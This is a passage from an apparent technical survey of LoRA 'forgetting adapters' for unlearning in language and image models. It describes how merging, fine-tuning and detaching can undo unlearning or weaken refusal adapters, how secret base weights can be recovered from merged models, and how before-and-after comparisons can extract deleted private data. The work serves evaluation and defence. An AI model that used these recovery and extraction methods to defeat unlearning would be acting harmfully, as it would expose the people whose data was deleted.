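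### What happens inside a layer

With a forgetting adapter B_f A_f and a task adapter B_t A_t, a layer computes

$$y = Wx + B_fA_fx + B_tA_tx$$

Apart from rounding, it makes no difference which adapter the owner loads first, or whether the task adapter is already merged into W.

A layer with two inputs and two outputs shows how the adapters can conflict. Let W be the identity, so that x = (1, 0) comes out unchanged, and let the first output number stand for how strongly the layer supports a forgotten answer. A forgetting adapter with A_f = (1, 0) and B_f = (−1, 0) takes that number from 1 to 0. Now add a task adapter:

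- With A_t = (0.6, 0.8) and B_t = (1, 0), the task adapter responds to x with 0.6 and adds it to the first output, which rises from 0 to 0.6.
- With A_t = (0, 1) and the same B_t, it doesn't respond to x at all, and the first output stays at 0.
- With A_t = (0.6, 0.8) and B_t = (0, 1), it responds but changes only the second output, so the forgetting holds.

The task adapter therefore revives the answer only if it responds to the forgotten prompt and also pushes towards the forgotten answer.

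This exact addition holds only within one layer, because each adapter changes what later layers receive. Write F₁ and T₁ for the two updates in the first layer, and F₂ and T₂ for those in the second. Even if both weight matrices are the identity and nothing nonlinear lies between them, the result is

$$(I + F_2 + T_2)(I + F_1 + T_1)x$$

When both adapters run, multiplying out the two layers gives the terms F₂T₁x and T₂F₁x, which don't appear when either adapter runs alone. In F₂T₁x, the second layer's forgetting update acts on what the task adapter added in the first layer. Real models also have attention and nonlinear functions between layers, so testing each adapter separately can't predict what the pair will do.

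The unlearning adapter and the task adapter sometimes modify different matrices. PEFT, Hugging Face's adapter library, puts LoRAs on the query and value matrices by default, whereas unlearning seems to work better with the adapter on the feed-forward matrices. In that case, the two adapters interfere only through the activations.

A forgetting adapter that sits after a block, like UUE-L, acts on the task adapter's output, unlike one beside a matrix. In the example, the first task adapter raises the layer's first output to 1.6, but the forgetting adapter then multiplies it by zero, so what was removed does not return. Anything useful the task adapter contributes in that direction is lost too. Converting UUE-L to an ordinary LoRA removes this effect, because the converted adapter no longer acts on the task adapter's output.

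### Ways of combining two adapters

The table shows the results of applying several combination methods to the first task adapter in the example. The forgetting adapter alone would give 0, and the base model gives 1.

| Method | First output |
|---|---|
| Apply both separately | 0.6 |
| Concatenate the factors | 0.6 |
| Add the products at half strength | 0.8 |
| Add the factors | 1.0 |
| TIES | 0.0 |
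| DARE, dropping half the entries | −1.0, 0.2, 1.0 or 2.2 |

Concatenation stacks the two adapters' A matrices and places their B matrices side by side. The product of the combined matrices is exactly B_f A_f + B_t A_t, so a rank-16 forgetting adapter and a rank-32 task adapter become one rank-48 adapter with the same effect as running both. Each adapter's scale, α/r, must first be multiplied into its factors.

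Adding the factors looks similar but gives a different result:

$$(B_f + B_t)(A_f + A_t) = B_fA_f + B_tA_t + B_fA_t + B_tA_f$$

The last two terms pair each adapter's output directions with the other's input directions. In the example, the B matrices are (−1, 0) and (1, 0), which sum to zero, so the combined adapter has no effect on any input. Both the forgetting and the task skill are lost.

Owners could easily choose this method by accident. AdapterHub's *Merging Adapters*, the documentation of another adapter library, gives it as the default. PEFT also offers a method that adds the products instead and then compresses the sum with a singular value decomposition, which can discard small but important parts of the forgetting. Hugging Face's *PEFT welcomes new merging methods* contrasts this with merging the individual factors. Ludwig is a training tool built on PEFT, and its *Multi-Adapter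 PEFT* describes the "linear" option as a weighted sum of the weight changes, so the same name can suggest a different calculation. Ludwig also normalises the merging weights, so an owner who asks for two adapters at equal weight gets half of each. In a sum of products, this leaves 0.8 of the forgotten answer.

TIES and DARE are designed to reduce interference by discarding entries. In *Tensorized Clustered LoRA Merging for Multi-Task Interference*, Su, Mo and colleagues (2025) describe TIES as pruning small entries, finding the dominant sign at each position and averaging only the entries that share it. In the example, the forgetting adapter's −1 outweighs the task adapter's 0.6, so TIES keeps the forgetting effect in full. If the task adapter were twice as strong, its 1.2 would outweigh the −1, TIES would discard the −1, and the output would rise to 2.2.

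DARE drops entries at random and scales up the rest to compensate. When it drops half, each remaining entry doubles, which produces the four equally likely outcomes in the table. Their average is 0.6, the same value that running both adapters gives. Over thousands of entries the errors partly cancel, but DARE can still drop the entries that suppress someone's address.

### What merging does to real adapters

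In *LoRI*, Zhang, You and colleagues (2025) merged four adapters for Llama-3-8B. This is the most relevant merging experiment on a language model because one of the four, like a forgetting adapter, is meant to suppress certain outputs. It is a safety adapter that made the model refuse harmful requests. The other three improved language understanding, school mathematics and coding. LoRI, their alternative to LoRA, freezes A at random values and trains only B. Random directions in a large space are nearly orthogonal, so the adapters' updates should interfere less with each other.

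| Adapters | Language | Mathematics | Code | Harmful requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LoRA, each alone | 87.1 | 64.4 | 50.8 | 91.6 |
| LoRA, concatenated | 85.0 | 57.8 | 22.3 | 84.4 |
| LoRA, factors added | 84.8 | 54.1 | 23.3 | 79.4 |
| LoRA, TIES | 72.6 | 24.0 | 51.7 | 77.8 |
| LoRA, DARE | 79.1 | 48.9 | 53.5 | 74.1 |
| LoRI, each alone | 87.3 | 63.2 | 63.2 | 92.8 |
| LoRI, concatenated | 83.2 | 55.8 | 62.2 | 86.6 |

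Concatenating the ordinary LoRAs nearly doubled the share of harmful requests that the model failed to refuse, from 8.4% to 15.6%. TIES and DARE brought the coding score back up but weakened refusals further. LoRI did better on code, but its share of unrefused harmful requests also rose, from 7.2% to 13.4%. Some of this may come from applying each adapter at reduced strength rather than from interference between adapters, since the merges are weighted averages, with a weight of 0.3 per adapter in one version of LoRI. Zhang, You and colleagues conclude that merging in a safety adapter may not be enough for applications that need strong guarantees.

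LoRI's orthogonality wouldn't guarantee forgetting either. A random A matrix responds at least slightly to almost any input, including a prompt about the forgotten person, and the trained B matrix can still push the output towards the forgotten answer.

Running adapters at half strength looks like a simple remedy for interference. *Audit Before You Merge* (Aharon, Glazer and Aharon, 2026) merged four public adapters, for mathematics, code, general language and medicine, into Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. It measured accuracy on GSM8K's school mathematics problems and HumanEval's programming tasks. MagMax, the last method in the table, keeps the larger adapter entry at each position.

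| Method | GSM8K | HumanEval |
|---|---|---|
| No adapters | 0.707 | 0.628 |
| All four at full strength | 0.603 | 0.445 |
| All four at half strength | 0.705 | 0.561 |
| TIES | 0.712 | 0.543 |
| DARE | 0.622 | 0.457 |
| MagMax | 0.685 | 0.524 |

Running the adapters at half strength brought the mathematics score back to the base model's level and recovered part of the coding score. But none of the four adapters had clearly improved GSM8K to begin with. The mathematics adapter alone lowered it to 0.660 and the general one to 0.654. Halving them helped because it moved the model back towards its base. That is the wrong direction for an unlearning adapter, because the base model still has the knowledge the adapter is meant to remove.

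Merging adapters at half strength can also erase the gain from a task adapter. On Mistral-7B, a different mathematics adapter raised the GSM8K score from 0.498 to 0.527, but the score fell to 0.492 after Aharon and colleagues merged it with a general-language adapter at half strength.

An owner could instead keep the forgetting adapter at full strength and reduce only the task adapter, though the task adapter would then have less effect. In the two-dimensional example, halving only the task adapter leaves 0.3 of the forgotten answer, compared with 0.8 when both are halved.

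Automatically tuning adapter strengths could also reverse the forgetting. When Aharon and colleagues searched for the strength of each adapter that gave the best GSM8K score, they got −0.5 for the mathematics adapter, and accuracy on the full test rose from 0.603 to 0.672. If a search based only on task performance gave a forgetting adapter a negative strength, it would strengthen the answers the publisher wanted to suppress. The forgetting adapter's strength should stay fixed during any such search.

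The size of an adapter's weight changes also affects merging. The mathematics adapter's total change to the weights was about 10 to 16 times as large as each of the others'. If a small forgetting adapter were merged with one that large, TIES would probably choose the larger adapter's sign in most conflicts, and MagMax would probably keep the larger adapter's change for most weights.

The task adapter may itself be faulty. One public adapter listed for Llama-3.1 was actually from Llama-3, and including it raised the loss on GSM8K from 9.2 to 21.7 points. Aharon and colleagues randomly sampled 80 public LoRAs and checked whether each had a matching base model and made a large enough change to have any effect, and only 7.5% passed both checks.

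No merging method is reliably best. TIES had the worst mathematics score in the LoRI comparison and the best in the audit. On Mistral-7B, Su and colleagues found that six standard methods all averaged between 61.8% and 62.9%, but they tested new tasks and didn't measure how well each adapter still did its original task. When Chen and Tan (2026), in *HiP-LoRA*, added independently trained LoRAs together on Llama-3.1-8B, scores fell by 20.2 points on average, or 13.8 with TIES. They attribute this to updates that concentrate on the strongest directions of the base weights. With their own adapters, which limit changes in those directions, scores fell by 5.4 points under plain addition, but an owner would have to retrain the task adapter to benefit.

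*A Second-Order Perspective on Model Compositionality and Incremental Learning* (2024) tested an actual forgetting update in image classifiers by combining adapters for a sequence of tasks and then subtracting one. On ImageNet-R, a set of unusual renderings of everyday objects, accuracy on the unwanted task fell from 77.8% to 22.8%, but accuracy on the other tasks also fell, to 52.7%. *UnGuide* (2025) used a weighted sum to combine two forgetting LoRAs in an image generator, one for an object and one for an artist's style. It provides only sample images as evidence that both effects survived.

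### When ordinary fine-tuning revives an erased concept

Training a task adapter might also bring back forgotten material, even when the training data doesn't contain it. In *Unstable Unlearning*, Suriyakumar, Alur and colleagues (2024) showed something close to this in Stable Diffusion. They erased a concept, fine-tuned the model on other images, and found that the concept could return, which they named concept resurgence.

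They tested seven erasure methods on four targets: 100 celebrities, the character Iron Man, three kinds of object (cars, ships and birds), and unsafe content such as violence and self-harm. They then fine-tuned on images chosen at random from the same broad category, excluding the erased concepts. After erasing the 100 celebrities, for example, they fine-tuned on pictures of other celebrities. They call these images unrelated, though pictures of other celebrities are fairly close to the erased ones.

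The table gives the percentage of test images in which automatic classifiers detected the unwanted concept, before and after fine-tuning.

| Erasure method | Celebrities | Iron Man | Objects | Unsafe content |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESD | 14.4 → 95.0 | 0.0 → 10.0 | 19.2 → 99.0 | 54.7 → 84.0 |
| EraseDiff | 0.0 → 69.3 | 0.0 → 36.7 | 0.2 → 99.5 | 31.7 → 87.6 |
| SHS | 7.5 → 89.3 | 0.0 → 13.3 | 39.9 → 99.9 | 40.3 → 84.8 |
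| SalUn | 36.3 → 93.9 | 0.0 → 10.0 | 83.1 → 91.3 | 84.0 → 87.2 |
| SDD | 55.6 → 96.5 | 0.0 → 10.0 | 0.0 → 35.5 | – |
| MACE | 4.2 → 39.1 | 10.0 → 26.7 | 4.5 → 3.3 | 27.5 → 31.9 |
| UCE | 0.1 → 0.4 | 0.0 → 0.0 | 2.3 → 3.0 | 64.9 → 67.0 |

Fine-tuning almost completely reversed the erasure for several methods. UCE was much more stable, but it had removed little of the unsafe content before fine-tuning. SDD has no result for unsafe content because it left the model unable to generate proper images of anything.

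After MACE erased ten celebrities, 20 fine-tuning steps on 250 images were enough to bring some of them back. Erasing more concepts at once made resurgence worse for ESD but not for the other six methods. Erased concepts sometimes appeared even when the prompt asked for something else, as when a prompt for an airplane produced a car.

UCE directly edits the cross-attention weights, which connect the prompt's words to the image, so that the erased name maps to something general such as "a celebrity". Suriyakumar and colleagues found no resurgence when they fine-tuned the UCE model with a LoRA, and a small amount when they trained all the weights. This is mildly encouraging for owners who use task adapters, but the erasure largely held under both kinds of training, so the result can't show that a LoRA is safe after a weaker erasure.

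They also analyse a simplified linear diffusion model. Let C be the set of directions that hold the forgotten concept and S the directions in which fine-tuning changes the weights. They measure the overlap by γ, the smallest eigenvalue of P_S P_C P_S, where P_S and P_C project onto the two sets. If unlearning was perfect, the part of the fine-tuning gradient that falls in C is at least

$$2\sqrt{1-\alpha_t}\,\sqrt{\gamma}$$

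where α_t is the share of the original image that remains at noise level t. They conclude that any overlap makes some resurgence inevitable.

The bound is weaker than that, so the experiments are better evidence than the theorem. Because γ is the smallest overlap, it is zero if even one fine-tuning direction has no overlap with the concept. Suppose the forgotten direction C is (1, 0) and fine-tuning can move only along S, the direction (0.6, 0.8). Then γ is 0.36. If fine-tuning can move in every direction of the plane, S includes C, yet γ drops to zero and the bound guarantees nothing.

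Suriyakumar and colleagues wrote the erasure into the same weights that they later fine-tuned. Fine-tuning can't change a frozen forgetting adapter, but a task adapter running beside it can cancel its effect. In the extreme case of deliberate retraining, *Robust Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Models via Simulating Brain Functional Localization* (2026) trained a new rank-4 LoRA on frozen erased models and restored Van Gogh's style in most images within 100 steps, including on models erased with SPM and UCE.

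Which weights an unlearning method edits seems to affect how easily a concept returns. *Projected Gradient Unlearning for Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2026) revived an erased golf ball by fine-tuning on only 50 images. Van Gogh's style returned when ESD had edited weights outside cross-attention, but not when it had edited only cross-attention. The proposed reason is that ordinary fine-tuning also updates the weights outside cross-attention, so it can directly reverse the changes made there. If that carries over to adapters, keeping the forgetting and task adapters on different matrices might help, but nobody has shown this for language models.

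Language models do show a similar effect when the unlearning changes their weights. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) describes earlier cases in which training on character descriptions revived a forgotten Harry Potter passage, and training on subjects such as chemistry undid the unlearning of business questions. It attributes much of the effect to similar sentence structure, which makes the new training move the weights in nearly the same direction as training on the forgotten text would. A task adapter trained on short questions and answers could therefore be risky if the forget set has the same format.

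*Invariance Makes LLM Unlearning Resilient Even to Unanticipated Downstream Fine-Tuning* (2025) also found that unrelated tasks could restore forgotten knowledge. Its method trains the unlearning so that the effect holds across different kinds of later fine-tuning, and it resisted recovery better than NPO and RMU. *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) offers a possible explanation for why related but harmless text revives knowledge, but it covers only knowledge gained through fine-tuning, and most of what a publisher has to remove comes from pre-training.

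### Whether to train with the forgetting adapter on

A model's owner can train a new task adapter with the forgetting adapter on or off. Leaving it on lets the task adapter learn from the activations it will receive in use, but the task adapter may also learn to undo the forgetting.

Suppose the owner's data includes an example that requires the forgotten answer, so the correct first output in the earlier example is 1. The task adapter has A_t = (0.6, 0.8), and B_t starts at zero.

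- With the forgetting adapter on, the layer outputs 0. The error is 1, and training raises the first entry of B_t until it reaches about 1.67. Since 1.67 × 0.6 = 1, the forgotten answer is back in full.
- With the forgetting adapter off, the layer already outputs 1. There is no error, B_t stays at zero, and the forgetting works when the owner attaches it later.

Real training changes many directions at once, so a task adapter trained with the forgetting adapter off may still strengthen the forgotten answer. It may also do its own job less well once the forgetting adapter changes its inputs. But the limited evidence agrees with the example. Resurgence happened when fine-tuning followed erasure, whereas McKinney and colleagues added a forgetting update after fine-tuning and still lowered accuracy on hazardous questions.

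The better default is probably to train the task adapter with the forgetting adapter off, then attach both and test task performance and forgetting. If task performance has dropped, the owner can train briefly with both adapters active and repeat the forgetting test. No study appears to have directly compared the two orders with the same forgetting adapter.

Training one adapter for both safety and a task carries a similar risk. Zhang, You and colleagues trained a safety adapter first, then continued training the same adapter on each task. With ordinary LoRA, training on about 170,000 language-understanding examples removed much of the refusal behaviour. A version of LoRI that trains only 10% of the entries in the matrix B preserved it best.

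Switching the forgetting adapter on and off at random while training a task adapter might produce a task adapter that works with or without it. In *Come Together, But Not Right Now*, Zhuang, Wang and colleagues (2025) report that randomly disabling layers of a LoRA early in training makes later merging more accurate, but they disabled layers of the adapter they were training rather than a separate forgetting adapter.

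If the owner's training added the unwanted information, *MAAT* offers the alternative of editing the task adapter itself. It uses gradient ascent on the forget set, prunes the parts of the adapter most involved in the unwanted answers, subtracts a further update from B, and then repairs the skills the model should keep. The result is one revised task adapter, which the owner doesn't need to combine with a separate unlearning adapter.

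### What serving software allows

Software that supports multiple LoRAs often applies only one to each request. In vLLM, a widely used program for serving language models, users select an adapter by naming it in the request as if it were a separate model. vLLM's *LoRA Adapters* states, in its instructions for image and audio inputs, that "we only allow one LoRA per prompt". If a prompt contains two kinds of input and each has its own default adapter, vLLM applies neither adapter. The multi-LoRA service described in vLLM (2026) lets several customers share one GPU by swapping their adapters between requests. SGLang, another serving program, also takes one adapter name for each input.

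An owner who uses such a server has two practical options. The first is to concatenate the forgetting adapter with each task adapter and load the combined files, after raising the server's maximum rank if necessary. Requests for the base model or an old task adapter will still bypass the forgetting. The second is to merge the forgetting adapter into the base weights, save the result as a new base, and load the task adapters on top. This is usually safer because the forgetting then applies to every request.

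vLLM can also restrict adapters to certain matrices to improve speed. If an operator limits them to attention matrices, a forgetting adapter on the feed-forward matrices will have no effect.

PEFT can run two adapters on the same input, but according to Hugging Face's *PEFT documentation*, loading a second adapter into its mixed-adapter model leaves only the first one active until the owner activates both by name. PEFT can't save that combination as a single model, so a script has to rebuild it each time. In the related Transformers library, selecting one adapter disables the others but keeps them in memory (Hugging Face's *Transformers documentation*), so an adapter can be in memory without running.

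PEFT also lets an owner use different adapters for different prompts in one batch, but Hugging Face warns that this doesn't work while any adapter is temporarily merged. To use mixed batches with the forgetting adapter merged, the owner would have to merge it permanently and reload the result as an ordinary base model.

Automatic routing is a poor fit for a forgetting adapter. *LoRA on the Go* (Lee, Das and colleagues, 2025) selects 20 adapters from a pool of 260 for each prompt and gives them weights that sum to one. At the average weight of 0.05, the forgetting adapter in the two-dimensional example would lower the forgotten answer only from 1 to 0.95. On many prompts, the router might not select the forgetting adapter. The forgetting adapter should therefore stay outside the pool and run at full strength on every prompt.

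### Testing the combination

The owner needs to test the model with neither adapter, with each one alone, and with both. These invented results show how to read the four scores:

| Active adapters | Forgotten questions answered correctly | Task accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 60% | 40% |
| Forgetting only | 4% | 39% |
| Task only | 62% | 85% |
| Both | 19% | 81% |

Here the task adapter brings back 15 points of forgotten knowledge, and the forgetting adapter lowers task accuracy by 4 points. Testing only "neither" and "both" would show accuracy on the forgotten questions falling from 60% to 19%, but not that the forgetting adapter removes much more knowledge when it runs alone. If "both" had scored about 62% on those questions, the most likely explanation would be that the forgetting adapter wasn't running.

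1. Set limits in advance for how much forgotten material the model may reveal and how much task accuracy it may lose.
2. Check that both adapters are active. At the first matrix that either adapter changes, the change in output with both should equal the sum of the changes with each alone, up to rounding. If the two adapters start at different layers, check the first matrix of each one separately.
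3. Run all four configurations on the same prompts with the same generation settings. Include reworded versions of the forgotten questions, and some in the format of the task adapter's training data. Add a general test to catch damage outside the task.
4. Repeat the test on the system that users will actually reach, with the same merged files, quantisation and server. A result from two separate adapters in PEFT doesn't cover a merged 4-bit copy in vLLM.
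5. Repeat it whenever either adapter changes.

The forgetting test needs enough questions to detect rare failures. If the model reveals nothing on 300 independent questions, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 1% at 95% confidence. If the combination fails and the adapters were merged in a way that reduces their strength or discards entries, the owner should first try applying them separately or concatenating them exactly. If the combination still fails, the owner can weaken the task adapter or retrain it on different data, then run the four tests again.

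## Undoing the forgetting by removing the adapter

Detaching a forgetting adapter restores the original model exactly, including everything the adapter was suppressing. This takes no training, no forget set and almost no skill, because anyone who has the base model's files can simply load them without the adapter. How much this matters depends on who has the files and whether they want the forgetting to last.

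### When it helps to be able to undo a deletion

Developers such as Toufikuzzaman and colleagues present detachment as an advantage, and for a publisher acting in good faith it often is. A publisher may suppress information about the wrong person because two people share a name, or may act on a forged request. The adapter may also damage a skill that nobody thought to test. In each case, the publisher can remove the adapter and restore the model exactly as it was.

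If the publisher trained a separate adapter for each request, it can undo a mistaken request by detaching that adapter and leaving the rest attached. If a single adapter covers all requests, detaching it would bring back everything the model was meant to forget, so the publisher has to retrain the adapter without the mistaken request.

A publisher who unlearns by rewriting the weights can also undo mistakes, but only by keeping a full copy of the old model. With either method, a deletion is reversible only while someone keeps weights that still contain the deleted material. As a compromise, the publisher could allow a fixed period for corrections, then merge the adapter and destroy their own copies of the old base model.

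Wang and colleagues don't fully address this trade-off. They say that methods that leave a model's parameters unchanged are easy to deploy but insecure, because the forgotten knowledge may remain accessible. They classify their own method as one that updates parameters, because it inserts new modules and trains them. But the original weights stay frozen, so the same objection applies to their adapter whenever someone can remove the modules.

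### Who can detach it

Users of a hosted service only send prompts and receive text, so they cannot detach the adapter. For them, an adapter that runs on every request has the same effect as rewriting the weights. The host can still accidentally undo the forgetting, for example if a server fails to load the adapter and answers from the base model. A thief who copied the host's files would also get the intact base. The host can reduce both risks by merging the adapter into the base weights and keeping the unmerged base off the machines that serve users. It can also set any server that still loads a separate adapter to refuse requests when loading fails.

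A company that runs its own copy and wants to honour deletions is in a similar position, but has more ways to make mistakes. A new team might download the base model again for another project, or an administrator might restore an old backup. Merging the adapter into the shared copy guards against most of these mistakes, as long as someone repeats the forgetting test after each reinstallation. A forgetting adapter is most useful in this case because the company wants to comply.

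The adapter can't stop someone who has the open weights from getting the forgotten material, because they can run the model without it. Rewriting all the weights wouldn't stop them either, since they could keep using the old version.

The choice of method does affect future downloads. A publisher who replaces the base with unlearned weights stops supplying the material, whereas leaving the base on the download page with an adapter beside it keeps the material available to every new visitor. A publisher of open weights should therefore at least replace the base with a version that has the adapter merged in, and offer the separate adapter only to people who already have models built on the old base.

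### Whether merging makes it permanent

Merging the adapter into the base weights leaves no separate file to remove, but anyone who has the adapter can subtract it. Suppose a publisher replaces the base W with the merged model W + BA on its download page, and also publishes BA for people who have already fine-tuned W. Someone who never had W can then download both and recover W by subtracting BA.

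Rounding error is only a small obstacle, because each original weight was a 16-bit number and rounding the result of the subtraction to the nearest 16-bit number will usually recover it exactly. Further fine-tuning doesn't prevent subtraction either. If an owner's fine-tuning has added Δ to the merged weights, subtracting BA leaves W + Δ, which is the fine-tuned model without the forgetting update. This model might not work perfectly, because the later training may have adjusted to that update, but it could still recall the forgotten material. Quantising the merged model prevents exact subtraction, but an approximate result may be enough to restore the knowledge.

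The publisher could send the adapter only to known owners, but any of them could pass it on. For a popular open model, there is little need to subtract the adapter, because old copies of the base model remain on other websites, in company archives and on private computers. Merging therefore protects against mistakes and casual misuse, but not against a holder determined to recover the forgotten material.

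Merging the adapter into the base model offers more protection when the publisher has kept the base private. An outsider who has only the merged weights, W + BA, can't tell which part came from the adapter, but someone with several such models built on the same base may be able to.

### Recovering a secret base from several merged models

*Recovering the Pre-Fine-Tuning Weights of Generative Models* (Horwitz, Kahana and Hoshen, 2024) considers an attacker who has several models, each made by merging a different LoRA into the same base model, but who has neither the base nor the LoRA files. The paper's method, Spectral DeTuning, looks for one shared matrix that differs from each model's matrix only by a low-rank update. Countless matrices would fit a single model, but additional models narrow the choice. The method doesn't require training data or running the models.

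They tested it on an image classifier (ViT), on Stable Diffusion 1.5 and on the language model Mistral-7B. The table gives the base-10 logarithm of the mean squared error in the recovered weights, averaged over layers. A value of −16 means a typical error of about one hundred-millionth per weight. For comparison, the table also shows how far a single fine-tuned model and a plain average of the models are from the base.

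| Base | Merged models used | One fine-tuned model | Plain average | Spectral DeTuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT | 5 | −4.6 | −5.2 | −15.9 |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 5 | −6.9 | −7.5 | −17.8 |
| Mistral-7B, instruction tuning | 12 | −8.7 | −9.3 | −16.5 |
| Mistral-7B, preference tuning | 8 | −9.9 | −10.8 | −22.1 |

These errors are tiny, and the recovered models behaved almost exactly like the originals. Images from the recovered Stable Diffusion scored 0.009 against the original's on a measure of visual difference where zero means identical, compared with 0.514 for the fine-tuned models. The Stable Diffusion LoRAs came from a public marketplace, so the result doesn't depend on adapters the researchers trained themselves. Recovering Mistral-7B took less than five minutes on a cluster of desktop graphics cards.

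The method requires all the models to share a base, although a model from another base is easy to spot because its difference from the others isn't low-rank. It also needs more models at higher ranks. With five ViT models, the error was −15.6 at rank 8 but only −4.8 at rank 32, which is hardly any recovery. However, high rank isn't a dependable defence, as the error was still −14.5 with six Stable Diffusion LoRAs of ranks between 8 and 100.

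Horwitz and colleagues didn't test forgetting adapters, and the risk to a publisher that uses them would depend on how it releases its models. Suppose the publisher merges one forgetting update F into a secret base W and releases W + F. Other people then merge their own LoRAs into that release, giving W + F + T₁, W + F + T₂ and so on. These models share the matrix W + F, so their method would recover the publisher's release, with the forgetting still in place.

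The base is more exposed if the publisher returns to W for each release and trains a fresh adapter on all the requests so far, because the releases W + F₁, W + F₂ and so on then all share W. After a year of monthly releases, outsiders would have twelve models, as many as Horwitz and colleagues used in their experiment on instruction-tuned Mistral. Building each release on the previous one should avoid this, because every version would then contain F₁, but damage to the model's other abilities may build up from one request to the next.

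### A base that fails without its adapter

Horwitz and colleagues knew of no defence in 2024, and pointed out that nobody can recall models already released. Ahn, Kwon and colleagues have since proposed one in *LoREnc* (2026). They remove the strongest few components of each weight matrix, four in most of their tests, and put them into the adapters of authorised users. Part of each adapter stays in secure hardware on the user's device. An authorised user's model computes the same outputs as before, but the base model is broken without the adapter.

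In tests, the stripped Stable Diffusion produced meaningless images, and Llama 3's perplexity rose by 8,793, so its text was useless. Authorised outputs matched the originals apart from negligible rounding errors, and the extra computation was below 1%. Spectral DeTuning didn't recover the base model, even as the number of collected models grew.

Ahn and colleagues designed their scheme to protect commercial models, but a publisher could put a forgetting update into the same adapter. Detaching it would then leave a broken model instead of restoring what was forgotten. Nobody seems to have tried this, and there are reasons to doubt that the protection would hold. Fine-tuning the stripped Stable Diffusion on 100,000 examples raised its CLIP score from 0.118 to 0.231. The original scored 0.267, so fine-tuning recovered about three quarters of the lost score, although Ahn and colleagues call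 the result far below the original. They claim practical resistance, not a cryptographic guarantee, and assume that the secure hardware never leaks its keys.

The scheme also doesn't help once the full base model is public. A model that runs only with keys held in approved hardware is not open-weight in the usual sense, so the defence suits companies that install models on customers' devices better than it suits publishers of open weights.

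### What the two versions reveal together

A forgetting adapter can also help reveal what people asked to have deleted, which would be hard to work out from the base model alone. Anyone who has both can compare the model before and after forgetting, and the differences point towards the deleted material.

Wu, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking the Gold Standard*, measured how much such a comparison helps. They fine-tuned one model on a whole dataset and another, from the same starting weights, on all but a randomly chosen tenth. The second model is the result of exactly unlearning that tenth of the fine-tuning data. Their attacker knows the beginning of each forgotten passage, such as the first half of a sentence, and tries to reproduce the rest. The attack uses the differences between the two models' predictions to steer the output towards what the first model learned from the forgotten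 passages.

The table shows how often the result contained at least 90% of the real text, as measured by ROUGE-L. The WMDP text here consists of ordinary biology papers and includes none of the benchmark's hazardous questions.

| Forgotten text | Model | After only (%) | Before only (%) | Both (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MUSE news articles | Phi-1.5 | 0.6 | 11.4 | 24.9 |
| MUSE news articles | Llama-2-7B | 1.4 | 42.4 | 49.6 |
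| TOFU invented authors | Phi-1.5 | 0.7 | 10.0 | 20.2 |
| TOFU invented authors | Llama-2-7B | 1.2 | 18.5 | 21.8 |
| WMDP biology papers | Phi-1.5 | 1.1 | 7.9 | 21.8 |
| WMDP biology papers | Llama-2-7B | 0.6 | 6.2 | 8.7 |

The retrained model alone reveals very little of the text, as it should. Comparing it with the original model more than doubles extraction from Phi-1.5, though the gains on Llama-2-7B are smaller. Wu and colleagues found that the comparison helps less when the original has memorised the text well, probably because there is less left to extract.

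Another test used 1,000 invented patient records, 100 of which the second model never saw. An attacker who knew details such as a patient's name and date of birth exactly recovered the rest of the record 14% of the time with the original model alone, and 21% of the time with both models.

A forgetting adapter doesn't produce an exactly retrained model, so these figures probably overstate the risk. In their appendix, Wu and colleagues repeated the TOFU test on Phi-1.5 with six forms of approximate unlearning, based on gradient ascent and negative preference optimisation. The original model alone allowed exact recovery 7.0% of the time. Adding the exactly retrained model raised this to 12.0%, but adding an approximately unlearned model instead raised it only to between 7.3% and 9.0%.

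The gains were smaller when the model was damaged. Plain gradient ascent ruined the model's answers on retained data, and the comparison then added almost nothing because most of the differences were unrelated to the forget set. Gradient ascent combined with retain-set training preserved those answers best and leaked the most about the forget set. If the same holds for adapters, an adapter that changes only what it should would also reveal the most. No published study appears to have measured this with a forgetting adapter and its base model.

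Similar leaks occur in much simpler models. In *Reconstruction Attacks on Machine Unlearning*, Bertran, Tang and colleagues (2024) trained linear regressions to predict income from US survey records, deleted one person's record and retrained. They reconstructed the deleted record almost perfectly using the model's coefficients before and after the deletion, plus other records from the same population. With access to only one model, a leading attack did barely better than chance at telling whether a record had been in the training data, so the deletion request itself created most of the risk. Reconstructions from simple image classifiers were less exact but closely resembled the deleted pictures.

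Qian, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Benchmarking Privacy Vulnerabilities in Selective Forgetting with Large Language Models*, compared many such attacks under the same conditions. One task was to tell whether a chest X-ray had been in an image classifier's training data and later deleted. Using only the class labels the models returned, an attacker with just the original model was right 50.0% of the time, no better than chance, while the best attack using both the original and the unlearned model was right 81.3% of the time. In a reconstruction test with another classifier, the cosine similarity between the reconstructions and the deleted X-rays rose from 0.50 to as much as 0.95. They also report that attacks designed for image classifiers carried over to the language model GPT-Neo.

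Those image tests used full retraining, but approximate unlearning of image classifiers can leak too. *WARP* (Maheri, Cadet and colleagues, 2025) tested six approximate methods against an attacker who had the weights from before and after unlearning. The attack ranked a forgotten image above one the model had never seen in 64% to 94% of comparisons, where chance is 50%. The paper attributes the leak partly to how little these methods change the weights, since a small change made for one purpose carries a clear trace of the forgotten data. A forgetting adapter is also a small change made for one purpose, and it is already separate from the rest of the model.

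### Limiting what the comparison gives away

Maheri and colleagues propose hiding the trace by also shifting the weights in ways that barely change the model's predictions. This lowered the scores for all six methods, but they still ranged from 0.53 to 0.91. The paper reports a reduction of up to 92% in the attacker's advantage, which is hard to reconcile with its own table. The largest drop there, from 0.659 to 0.533, removes 79% of the advantage over chance. The extra shifts might also be difficult to store in a small low-rank file.

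Wu and colleagues tried two other defences. Training the second model on unrelated text as well, up to ten times the size of the forget set, reduced extraction only slightly. Adding random noise during training worked better. At high noise levels, an attacker with both models did little better than one with only the original, but the second model then performed barely better on retained text than the model before any fine-tuning. Qian and colleagues also found that existing defences had limited effect.

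A host that has never released its weights can avoid most of this by keeping both the base model and the adapter private. It is still exposed to anyone who recorded the model's token probabilities before the deletion and can query it again afterwards, a case that Wu and colleagues consider realistic.

A publisher of open weights has to decide whether distributing the adapter could harm the person it is meant to protect. For a bestselling novel, distributing it adds little risk, because anyone can guess that the model was made to forget the book and can buy a copy. But if an adapter was trained on one private individual's details, strangers could learn from it that this person asked to be forgotten, and could use it to help recover the details from the base model. Covering many people with one adapter should make each person harder to single out, but it may not do much to prevent extraction,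 because the size of the forget set made little difference in Wu and colleagues' tests.

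## Recovering the knowledge while the adapter is attached

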